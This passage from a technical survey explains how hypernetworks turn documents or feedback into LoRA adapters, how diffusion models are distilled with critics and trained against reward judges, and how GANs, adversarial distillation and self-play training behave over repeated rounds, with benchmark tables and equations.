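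The training objective comes from context distillation, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher has the document *c* in its prompt and the student does not. Ordinary context distillation fine-tunes the student separately for each document. Here, the hypernetwork *H* learns to produce the result directly:

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta(y \mid x, c)\ \big\|\ P_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

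The question *x* is about the document, and the teacher writes the answer *y*. The divergence is forward KL. The training set had about 3.2 million documents and passages, mostly from the web. Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights, wrote ten questions about each web document. The target, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, answered them with the document in its prompt, and the program stored the 16 highest scores at each token.

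Charakorn and colleagues tested the adapters on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. The table shows results for 100 passages, with scores relative to the same model's score when the passage is in its prompt.

| Method | Relative score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Context distillation on the test question itself | 0.99 | 9 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.87 | 0.09 seconds |
| Context distillation on 100 generated questions | 0.65 | 631 seconds |
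| Context distillation on 20 generated questions | 0.51 | 129 seconds |

The first row is an upper limit rather than a usable method, because it requires knowing the question in advance. The team expects ordinary distillation to overtake Doc-to-LoRA if given hundreds or thousands of questions per passage, but with much longer waits.

Training the hypernetwork took about five days on eight H200 processors, or 960 processor-hours. Distilling one passage with 100 questions takes 631 seconds on one such processor, so the hypernetwork makes up for its training time after about 5,500 passages, not counting the work of preparing its training data. But a developer who switches to another target model has to train a new hypernetwork.

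The hypernetwork can also handle inputs longer than its training examples. One test hid a four-digit number in a long, distracting text. The hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, yet the target model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times what fits in its prompt. However, every training example used the same question about the same kind of number, so the hypernetwork could discard everything else.

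Real documents were harder, with relative scores of 0.86, 0.53 and 0.48 on three sets of questions about long documents. Context distillation on 25 generated questions scored 0.75, 0.48 and 0.53, so it did better only on the last set. When the target model was Mistral-7B instead, every method that stored long documents in the weights did about as badly as having no document, and the team has no explanation for this.

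The choice of loss also mattered. In a shorter training run, matching the teacher's probabilities gave a relative score of 0.82 on SQuAD, compared with 0.76 for training on the text of the answers alone. In another experiment, the team replaced the model that reads the document with one that also accepts images. The hypernetwork, trained only on text, then converted pictures into adapters for the text-only Gemma model. With these adapters, Gemma picked the correct class from ten options 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

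### What a larger hypernetwork buys

In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) measured how a generated adapter's quality depends on the size of both networks. They built questions from chains of up to four facts in a large public database. One question is where the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship was born. For each question, the hypernetwork read several facts, usually four, one of them relevant, and generated a rank-4 adapter for a frozen Qwen2.5 model.

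The loss followed a power law, $L = a x^{b}$, where *x* is the size being varied and *b* is negative. For hypernetwork width, *b* was −0.096 on familiar subject areas, so doubling the width reduces the loss by 6.4% ($2^{-0.096} \approx 0.936$). Doubling the number of layers reduces it by 5.9%, and doubling the size of the target model reduces it by 14.5%. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore lower the loss more by spending it on the target model than on the hypernetwork.

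The team also fine-tuned target models of various sizes directly. Converting its fitted exponents in the same way gives the reduction in loss for each doubling of the target's size:

| Method | Familiar subjects | New subjects | New subjects, reworded | New subjects, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork | 14.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 15.9% | 9.9% | 5.6% | 7.9% |
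| Full fine-tuning | 15.9% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 6.8% |

Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that hypernetworks generalise better as the target grows. This conclusion is based on rates of improvement, and a method can improve faster than others while still being worse. For a target with 7 billion weights, the fitted formulas give losses on familiar subjects of about 0.43 for the hypernetwork, 0.38 for LoRA and 0.32 for full fine-tuning.

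The paper is also inconsistent about the test conditions. It says that no method has access to the collection of facts when answering, but also that the hypernetwork's adapters depend on facts supplied at that point. If the hypernetwork did receive the relevant fact, it had information that the fine-tuned models lacked. The hypernetwork's size is another drawback, since the largest one had about 2.5 billion weights and its target only 1.5 billion.

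### Merging generated adapters

A system that creates one adapter per document soon has thousands, and a question may require facts from several. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a developer can combine these adapters. They generated adapters for 500 passages with Doc-to-LoRA and with SHINE, another hypernetwork for documents. For comparison, they also fine-tuned ordinary adapters on the same passages.

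The generated adapters were more alike than fine-tuned ones. The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Fine-tuned adapters for different passages averaged between 0.001 and 0.025. Doc-to-LoRA's adapters averaged 0.14 and SHINE's 0.89, so most of a SHINE adapter is the same whatever document it came from. The generated updates were also much larger. SHINE's averaged 209 in size, while fine-tuned updates to the same model had sizes of 6 to 9.

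The similarity explains why simply adding the adapters fails. If *N* updates each have size *s* and every pair has similarity *c*, their sum has size

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta W_i \Big\rVert = s\sqrt{N + N(N-1)\,c}$$

For ten unrelated updates this is 3.2*s*, but for ten SHINE updates it is 9.5*s*. The shared part becomes nearly ten times as strong as the target model can use. In the team's tests, the model answered no questions correctly with the sum of ten SHINE adapters. Averaging keeps the shared part at its normal strength but cuts each document's own contribution to a tenth.

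Yang and colleagues therefore merge earlier. They average the hypernetwork's internal vectors for the documents, add a correction computed by a small trained network, and pass the result through the hypernetwork's original output layer. The merged adapter has the same rank as a single one. The table shows how much Doc-to-LoRA's answers on SQuAD overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. With a separate adapter for each passage, the score was 66.8.

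| Merging method | 2 passages | 5 passages | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the updates | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 |
| Averaging the updates and compressing to rank 8 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Averaging the internal vectors | 47.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 |

Latent Merger did best, but with ten passages it lost more than two thirds of the original score. A rank-8 adapter may be too small for ten passages. For questions that combine facts from two documents, the version trained on SQuAD was no better than averaging the internal vectors. A version trained on more varied data raised accuracy from 36% to 42%.

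### Written feedback as a weight change

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vSFT*, generate the adapter from feedback on the student's own failed attempts instead of from a task description or a document. The student is an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, and it can try each task up to ten times:

1. The hypernetwork turns the general instructions, a few examples and any earlier feedback into an adapter.
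2. The agent attempts the task with this adapter, without that text in its prompt.
3. If the attempt fails, a supervisor model reads the record of it and writes down what went wrong, along with a skill that might help in similar tasks.
4. The program adds the feedback to a short queue, and the hypernetwork generates a new adapter that replaces the old one.

The queue of text accumulates from one attempt to the next, and the hypernetwork converts it into weight changes from scratch each time, so the weight changes themselves do not accumulate.

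The hypernetwork has Doc-to-LoRA's architecture and starts from its trained weights, which gave success rates near zero without further training. To train it, the team first ran the agent with the feedback in its prompt, a method called Reflexion, and kept the successful attempts. The hypernetwork then learned to produce adapters that made the agent likely to take the same actions without the feedback in its prompt.

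The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 agent that acted as its own supervisor. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, such as putting a clean tomato in the microwave, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO for agents.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, up to ten attempts | 78.8% | 30.8% |
| GRPO | 84.0% | 44.2% |
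| GiGPO | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| vSFT, one attempt | 64.7% | 24.5% |
| vSFT, up to ten attempts | 92.7% | 49.0% |

vSFT does far worse than reinforcement learning on the first attempt, and its strength is in using feedback. Extra attempts alone do not explain its result on ALFWorld, since nine attempts per task raised GRPO only to 85.8%. However, the team sampled those attempts with so little randomness that they may have been nearly identical. The loop also depends on finding out after each attempt whether it succeeded, which an agent in actual use often cannot do.

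Preparing vSFT for ALFWorld took 54 hours on one processor, compared with 623 for GRPO. The supervisor only has to supply text, so it can be a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden. As with teachers, the strongest supervisor did not always produce the best results. On WebShop, the success rate was 56.0% with GLM-5.1 as the supervisor, 54.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 49.0% with the agent's own feedback.

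Wen and colleagues also merged the adapters from many tasks into one, which helped the agent on new tasks in a single attempt. By contrast, the results for merged documents were poor. This is probably because advice about household tasks overlaps enough for averaging to reinforce it, while facts from unrelated passages have little in common.

SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models, gives the model more control over its own update. The model writes its own training text, for example a list of implications of a passage, and can choose settings such as the learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning then applies the update, and the updated model's performance on a test is the reward for what it wrote. Training is slow because each reward requires a fine-tuning run, and every later update requires another run. A hypernetwork is faster to use but produces no comparable training text for a developer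 to check.

### Inspecting a generated update

A hypernetwork turns text that a person can read into millions of numbers that a person can't. When Charakorn and colleagues plotted Text-to-LoRA's adapters, those for related tasks formed clusters. This shows that the adapters have some order, but not what any one of them does. The vSFT team argues that developers can store and edit adapters as text and generate the weights only when needed. Developers can then read the intended change, but the adapter can also change things the text does not mention.

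Doc-to-LoRA's adapted model does worse than two alternatives when a question has nothing to do with the document. Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork a chapter of an unrelated book and then asked the SQuAD questions. The adapted model scored 0.126, while the unadapted model with the same chapter in its prompt scored 0.175 and ordinary context distillation scored 0.203. The hypernetwork had trained only on questions about the document it was given, and the researchers suspect that it learned to generate adapters as if every question would be about that document. The large component that generated adapters share might reflect this, but nobody has tested the connection.

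The vSFT adapters had stranger side effects. The team made one from ALFWorld's instructions and examples and tested it on unrelated tasks with long prompts. Accuracy at looking up values in a long list fell from 54.6% to 12.4%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions about English texts rose from 17.8% to 64.3%. Neither change was predictable from ALFWorld's instructions, which cover household tasks such as opening cupboards and heating food. A hypernetwork can generate an adapter in less than a second, but a developer has to test each new adapter on other tasks to find out what else it changed.

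## How do image generators learn from other generative models?

A diffusion model refines a whole image over many steps instead of producing tokens, so a teacher can't grade its output one token at a time, as it can with a language model. Each step takes at least one pass through a large network, so developers usually distil image generators to reduce the number of steps. The student is often as large as its teacher but needs only one to four steps, while the teacher needs 50 or more. Developers also train image generators with judges, so that the images follow the prompt more closely or appeal more to people.

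### How removing noise gives a direction

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a real image *x* and mixes in random noise ε:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

The noise level *t* sets how much of the image (α_t) and how much noise (σ_t) the mixture contains. The network learns to estimate the original image from the noisy image and the noise level. Its estimate, μ(*x_t*, *t*), is blurry at high noise levels because many originals could have produced the same noisy image, and the network learns their average.

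The estimate also gives the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. Researchers call this direction the score:

$$s(x_t, t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) = \frac{\alpha_t\,\mu(x_t, t) - x_t}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability density of images with that much noise. The score contains one number for every value in the image and is unrelated to the ratings a judge gives.

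### Score distillation

Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, used scores to create three-dimensional objects from captions, although there was little three-dimensional data to train on. Each object starts with random parameters. The program renders it from a random angle, adds noise to the picture, and has Google's image model Imagen predict the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. Imagen's weights stay fixed, and the object's parameters θ change according to this gradient:

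$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SDS}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[w(t)\,\big(\hat\varepsilon(x_t; c, t) - \varepsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

The picture is *x*, the caption is *c*, and *w*(*t*) is a weight for the noise level. The bracket compares the noise Imagen predicted with the noise the program added. If Imagen's prediction includes part of the picture as noise, the update removes that part. The last factor converts the change in the picture into a change in the object.

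The bracket is a difference between two scores. Imagen's predicted noise is its score multiplied by −σ_t. The added noise gives the score of a second distribution, which consists of noisy copies of this one picture. A simple formula gives that score exactly, but only for one picture at a time. DreamFusion builds a new object from scratch for each caption, whereas an image generator has to produce many different images, and no formula describes their distribution.

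### Distribution matching distillation

Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, solved this by training a second diffusion model on the student's images. Later papers call this model the critic. It learns what the student's images look like and does not assess their quality. Researchers had already used a second model in this way for three-dimensional objects. Distribution matching distillation (DMD) applies the idea to a whole generator, and *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) describes the usual starting point, in which both the student and the critic begin with the teacher's weights. Training then repeats these steps:

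1. The student *G* turns random noise *z* into an image in a single pass.
2. The program adds a random amount of fresh noise to the image.
3. The frozen teacher denoises the result, which gives the direction towards more realistic images.
4. The critic denoises the same noisy image, which gives the direction towards the student's typical images.
5. The program subtracts one score from the other and uses the difference to update the student.
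6. The critic trains on the student's images with the ordinary denoising loss, so that it keeps up as the student changes.

The gradient for the student is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DMD}} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\alpha_t\,\big(s_{\text{critic}}(x_t,t) - s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t,t)\big)\,\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

where the weight $w_t$ keeps the updates at a similar size across noise levels. Training moves against the gradient, so the student's images move in the teacher's direction and away from the critic's.

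In an example with a one-pixel image, the student generates a brightness of 0.50, and noise raises it to 0.58, with α_t = 1 and σ_t = 0.2. The teacher estimates that the original brightness was 0.70, so its score is (0.70 − 0.58)/0.04, or +3. The critic, which was trained mostly on darker images from this student, estimates 0.46, so its score is −3. The teacher's score is higher by 6, so the update makes the student's images brighter. Once the student produces the same distribution as the teacher, an accurate critic makes the same estimates as the teacher and the updates stop.

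Without the critic, the student would follow the teacher's score alone. The loss behind the gradient is the reverse KL, which has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[-\ln p_{\text{teacher}}(x) + \ln p_{\text{student}}(x)\big]$$

A student can minimise the first part by always producing the most probable image, but the second part penalises it for concentrating on a few images. On-policy distillation for language models subtracts the same two log-probabilities, and the student computes its own probability for every token. A one-step image generator outputs an image without a probability, so the critic has to supply the missing term.

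Yin and colleagues showed this on a simple distribution with two peaks. With the teacher's score alone, all the samples collapsed onto the nearest peak. Adding the critic spread them out around that peak, but they still missed the other. The team added a regression loss to recover both peaks. The teacher first generated images from a stored set of noise inputs, and the student learned to produce similar images from the same noise.

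The first full-scale test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower, and therefore better, when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones.

| Model | Passes per image | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 512 | 2.32 |
| Consistency model, an earlier distillation method | 1 | 6.20 |
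| DMD | 1 | 2.62 |
| DMD without the distribution matching loss | 1 | 9.21 |

DMD also cut the generation time of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, from 2.59 to 0.09 seconds per image. Image quality fell more for this model, with FID rising from 8.78 to 11.49.

### Keeping the critic accurate

Generating the stored pairs of noise and images took a lot of compute. For SDXL, a larger text-to-image model, one pair takes about five seconds, so a set for 12 million prompts would take one A100 processor about 700 days. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024) removed the pairs from the method in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, but training became unstable. The average brightness of the student's images kept fluctuating, and FID on ImageNet worsened from 2.62 to 3.48.

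They traced the instability to a critic that was not updated often enough to track the student's changing output. Updating the critic five times for each student update brought FID back to 2.61. The improved method, DMD2, also borrows from generative adversarial networks by training a classifier to distinguish the student's images from real photographs. This lowered FID to 1.51, because training with real photographs could correct errors that the student would otherwise have copied from its teacher.

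With SDXL as the teacher, a four-step student reached an FID of 19.32, compared with 19.36 for the teacher with 100 passes. Yet human raters found the student's image better looking in only 24% of comparisons with the teacher's. FID can be a misleading measure of image quality. A version trained only with the classifier had by far the best FID, 13.77, but its images were less attractive and matched their prompts less well.

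More frequent updates do not help enough when the critic is too small. In *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one diffusion model on ImageNet in seven sizes, from 33 million to 951 million weights. When they kept the student and the critic at the smallest size and enlarged only the teacher, the student's FID improved from 34.0 to 28.5, then worsened to 40.2. With the largest teacher, the student collapsed (FID 247). When the critic grew with the teacher, the same small student improved at every size and reached an FID of 21.4.

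Every collapse in the study involved a critic smaller than its teacher. Earlier sections described strong teachers that produced poor students, where the suspected causes were usually the student's capacity or a mismatch between the two models. In these experiments, a larger critic was enough to make the strong teacher useful. Wu and colleagues have no theory of why a small critic fails. Their most lightweight remedy builds the critic from the frozen teacher with a LoRA update, which worked better than a full critic of the student's size and had less than 1% as many trainable weights.

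They also gave the critic the student's current step as an extra input. A four-step student produces a rough image at the first step and a detailed one at the last. An ordinary critic trains on images from all four steps without this input, so it learns the score of their mixture. A step-aware critic can learn a separate score for each step.

The team tested both changes on FLUX.2, a family of text-to-image models. The student model had 4 billion weights in every test. HPSv3 is a model that predicts which images people prefer, and DPG-Bench tests how well images follow long prompts.

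| Model | Steps | HPSv3 | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student: 4-billion teacher, 4-billion critic | 4 | 10.58 | 81.58 |
| Student: 9-billion teacher, 4-billion critic | 4 | 10.32 | 82.08 |
| Student: 9-billion teacher, 9-billion critic | 4 | 10.92 | 83.70 |
| Student: 9-billion teacher, step-aware 9-billion critic | 4 | 11.86 | 84.22 |
| Student: 32-billion teacher, step-aware 32-billion critic | 4 | 12.32 | 85.28 |
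| Undistilled 4-billion model | 50 | 10.51 | 82.88 |
| Undistilled 9-billion model | 50 | 10.58 | 85.28 |

The best student scored higher on HPSv3 than its 32-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 12.14 with 50 steps. This does not establish that the student's images are better, because HPSv3 is itself a model, and the students and the undistilled models may have used different amounts of guidance, a setting that strongly affects how images look.

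Guidance exaggerates the influence of the prompt. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt *c* and once without it, and the program extrapolates:

$$\hat\varepsilon = (1+\omega)\,\varepsilon(x_t; c, t) - \omega\,\varepsilon(x_t; t)$$

A larger ω makes images sharper and more faithful to the prompt but less varied. DMD applies guidance to the teacher but not to the critic, so the student learns to produce guided images directly. In *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of guidance by training students without the guidance term. These students produced images much like the teacher's unguided ones. Liu and colleagues also blame reverse KL and training at only a few fixed steps for DMD's often overly smooth images. Varying the steps at random during training gave finer detail.

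Wu and colleagues distilled the video generator Wan2.1 into a four-step student with 1.3 billion weights. With a 14-billion-weight teacher, enlarging the critic from 1.3 billion to 14 billion weights raised the student's total score on VBench, a set of video quality tests, slightly from 83.94 to 84.26, and step awareness raised it to 84.32. The student trained with a 1.3-billion-weight teacher and critic scored by far the highest on VBench's measure of motion, but only because its videos moved too much and contained visible errors.

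### Judges that compare an image with its prompt

A judge for images needs both the image and the prompt as input. One simple and fast kind builds on CLIP, a model trained to convert images and captions into vectors so that matching pairs point in similar directions. The similarity of the two vectors measures how well the image fits the text. HPSv2 and PickScore adapt this design to predict which of two images people would choose for a prompt.

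A vision-language model, which reads images and text and writes text, can answer more specific questions. For the prompt "two red apples on a blue plate", a developer can ask the model whether there are two apples, whether they are red and whether the plate is blue, then use its probability of answering "Yes" to each question as a reward. Rubrics and yes-or-no judges for language models work the same way.

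A reward can reach a diffusion model in two main ways. The direct way uses the judge's gradient. A language model draws separate tokens, which interrupts the path from the reward back to the weights, but an image consists of continuous numbers. The program can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the reward and pass this information back through the denoising network:

$$\nabla_\theta R\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t),\, c\big) = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \mu_\theta}\,\frac{\partial \mu_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial \theta}$$

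The judge rates the current estimate of the finished image because it cannot interpret the noisy image. Xie, Guo and Gong (2026) point out in *HyperAlign* that early estimates are blurry, which makes the reward inaccurate, and that gradients become unstable if they pass through many steps.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which needs only the reward, so it also works with a judge whose weights are hidden. If each denoising step adds a little noise, its result is a random draw with a known probability, much like a token sampled from a language model. Training can then make the steps that led to a highly rated image more probable. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO generate a group of images for each prompt and compare their rewards, as GRPO does with written answers.

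### What over-optimised images look like

Both methods aim to make well-rated images more common without changing the generator too much. The ideal result is

$$p_R(x \mid c) \propto p_\theta(x \mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,c)}{\gamma}\right)$$

where γ controls how far the reward may pull the generator from its original distribution. Suppose two images were equally probable, and the judge gives them 0.30 and 0.25. With γ = 0.05, the first becomes 2.7 times as probable as the second. With γ = 0.01, it becomes 148 times as probable, even if the judge's small preference came from nothing more than brighter colours.

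Over-optimised images look saturated, and images for the same prompt become alike. In Xie and colleagues' comparisons, some reward-trained versions of the image model FLUX.1 produced a single style, or even the same person, from different random noise. Over-optimised images may also follow the prompt less closely while the reward continues to rise.

### Weight changes during generation

HyperAlign tries to avoid this by adapting the generator to each image instead of making one permanent change. At every denoising step, a hypernetwork takes the prompt, the noise level and the unfinished image, and produces a rank-4 LoRA update for the attention layers. The team trained the hypernetwork by passing HPSv2's gradient back through the generator, and added a loss that keeps the adapted model's scores close to those for images people preferred.

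The second loss turned out to be essential. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Training signal | HPSv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.250 | 0.275 |
| HPSv2 reward only | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| Preferred images only | 0.274 | 0.275 |
| Both | 0.296 | 0.285 |

Training on the reward alone produced the highest HPSv2 rating, but the images were visibly saturated and matched the prompt worst, as measured by CLIP. Adding the preferred images lowered the reward somewhat and improved the match. Generating weights separately for each image therefore does not by itself prevent over-optimisation.

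The full method reduced but did not eliminate the damage on the much stronger FLUX.1. DyMO, included for comparison, uses gradients to adjust each image during generation without changing the model's weights. The team did not use ImageReward, another model of human preferences, in training.

| Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 0.307 | 1.02 | 0.265 | 15 |
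| DyMO | 0.300 | 1.06 | 0.271 | 300 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 1.14 | 0.234 | 15 |
| HyperAlign, new weights once per image | 0.353 | 1.24 | 0.251 | 16 |
| HyperAlign, new weights at every step | 0.361 | 1.25 | 0.260 | 20 |

HPSv2 was the training reward, so the other columns are better evidence. HyperAlign had the best ImageReward score of these methods, but its CLIP score was slightly below the original model's. It kept most of the variety, with an average difference of 0.50 between images for the same prompt, compared with 0.54 for FLUX.1 and 0.47 for DanceGRPO.

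The hypernetwork took 12 processor-hours to train for FLUX.1 and 8 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. DyMO would take 8 hours to generate just 178 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

GenEval is a more concrete test because it checks whether an image matches the objects, numbers, colours and positions in the prompt. HyperAlign raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's overall score from 0.39 to 0.52, while DanceGRPO reached 0.41. Much of HyperAlign's gain came from prompts with two objects, where the score rose from 0.39 to 0.66. The score for object positions rose only from 0.04 to 0.09.

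## What happens when the models train each other over many rounds?

The critic in distribution matching distillation has to keep training because the student's images keep changing. When training repeats like this, one model's errors can affect what the other learns next. The feedback can take three forms: a student's outputs can become training data for its own next version; the second model can learn along with the student, as the critic does; or one model can set tasks that the other learns to solve. Any of these loops can improve the models for several rounds and then make them drift from what the developer wanted, so most methods keep something fixed, such as a set of real examples or a program that checks answers.

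### Generative adversarial networks

The oldest well-known case is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator *G* turns random noise *z* into an example, such as an image. A discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an example is real. They train on the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ln D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

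The discriminator raises the shared training objective by assigning real examples a high probability of being real and generated ones a low probability, while the generator lowers it by producing examples that the discriminator rates as probably real. Developers usually alternate between updating the two models. At the solution, generated examples have the same distribution as real ones, and the discriminator assigns every example a probability of 0.5.

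Training may never reach that solution, because each update changes the problem that the other network faces. Suppose every real example is the number 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator gives a number *x* the score *wx*. The generator moves towards higher scores, while the discriminator tries to score 0 above θ. With a step size of η, the updates are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta w \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\theta$$

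The solution is θ = *w* = 0, but θ² + *w*² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. If η is 0.1 and the generator starts at 1, it swings past zero and returns to about 1.37 after 63 steps. Updating the two networks in turn stops the swings from growing but does not end them. A penalty that shrinks *w* by 10% at each step makes both numbers spiral in to zero.

GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of example. If the discriminator currently gives handwritten sevens the highest probability, the generator can do best by drawing only sevens. The discriminator then learns to reject sevens, and the generator may switch to ones. Neither network's loss directly rewards the generator for drawing all ten digits at once.

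### Adversarial distillation from text alone

A discriminator can also help to distil a teacher that returns only text. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call this generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The student is the generator. The discriminator is a classifier-style reward model that starts as a copy of the student. It learns to score the teacher's answer $y_T$ above the student's answer $y_S$ by minimising

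$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(D(x, y_T) - D(x, y_S)\big)\big]$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. A preference model trains on the same kind of loss, but here the teacher's answer always wins. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The student trains with SFT on the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart.
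2. The student writes eight answers to each prompt in a batch.
3. The discriminator's scores serve as rewards for a GRPO update of the student.
4. The discriminator trains on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's, and the loop returns to step 2.

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which had answered about 200,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the students' answers against its own reference answers, and a score of 50 means the two were equally good. The teacher scored 51.7 on prompts from the same collection as the training data.

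| Student | Before training | SFT on the teacher's text | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

These scores probably overstate GAD's performance somewhat. For each student, Chi and colleagues chose the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were not too long, and the largest GAD student still wrote answers a third longer than the teacher's. But human raters supported the ranking, preferring GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all the comparisons.

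The two networks have to be well matched. Without initial training for the discriminator, the 7-billion-parameter student scored only 49.0, no better than with SFT alone. Giving the smallest student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8, although larger discriminators had helped image generators. The discriminator also has to keep learning, since a student trained against a frozen one began to exploit it after about 300 steps.

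Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what an ideal discriminator would learn. Its score for an answer is

$$D^*(x, y) = \ln\frac{T(y \mid x)}{P_\theta(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The constant *c*(*x*) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's average. The remaining term equals the sum of the token advantages in on-policy distillation. GAD therefore estimates this sum from text alone, and only for whole answers, while on-policy distillation computes it from the teacher's probabilities.

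This target changes whenever the student does. In one of the team's GAD runs, the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above the student's 89% of the time on average, so the student's writing remained easy to recognise and the pair stayed far from the ideal solution. But the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% in six of 748 checks, once to 41%.

To steady training, the team drew half of each discriminator batch from answers the student wrote over roughly the previous 16 steps. Suppose the teacher answers correctly 80% of the time, the current student 20%, and recent versions of the student 50%. A discriminator trained only on the current student would ideally score correct answers higher than incorrect ones by ln 16, or 2.77. With half the batch from recent versions, the gap is 2.01, so a temporary lapse changes the reward less. The student still trains only on new answers.

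With this change, the discriminator fell below 50% only once, and average scores were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than with ordinary GAD. The same experiments suggest that ordinary GAD has a modest advantage over SFT on the teacher's text: 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and on which of three models judged the answers.

### An earlier version as the opponent

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does without a separate discriminator. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a student that has already trained on a set of example answers. In each round, the student answers prompts from that set, and a new version learns to prefer the dataset's answer *y* to the old version's answer *y′*:

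$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1 + \exp\left(-\lambda \ln\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \ln\frac{P_\theta(y' \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss with the dataset's answer always as the preferred one. The new version of the student then replaces the old one and writes the answers for the next round. The dataset does not change, which keeps successive versions from drifting away together. Once the student's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, the two can no longer be told apart.

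The team ran four rounds on a model with 7 billion weights, using 50,000 prompts. The model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1.04. By comparison, further passes of plain SFT over the full dataset added less than a point.

The shrinking gains follow from the method. If each round reached its exact optimum, the next version would be

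$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{P_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose 80% of the dataset's answers admit uncertainty where they should, and 50% of the student's do. With λ = 2, the student's share rises to 67%, 74% and 77% over three rounds. With λ = 0.4, it jumps to 97%, then falls to 15%, and the swings keep growing as they did in the GAN example. Actual training stops well short of the optimum in each round, so this calculation shows the risk of large updates but doesn't predict a particular run.

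SPIN can't take the student beyond the quality of its dataset, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They call the dataset human-annotated, but its dialogues came from OpenAI's models. The fixed target in this experiment was therefore another model's text, and SPIN improved the student further than SFT had with the same text.

### Judges that learn alongside the student

A model that judges quality is harder to keep stable while its weights are also changing than the second model in GAD, which only has to recognise the teacher's writing. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) uses one model both to answer prompts and to score those answers. The model trains on the resulting preferences with DPO, and the next version repeats the process. Both its answers and its judgements improved over the rounds, although the researchers expect the gains to level off.

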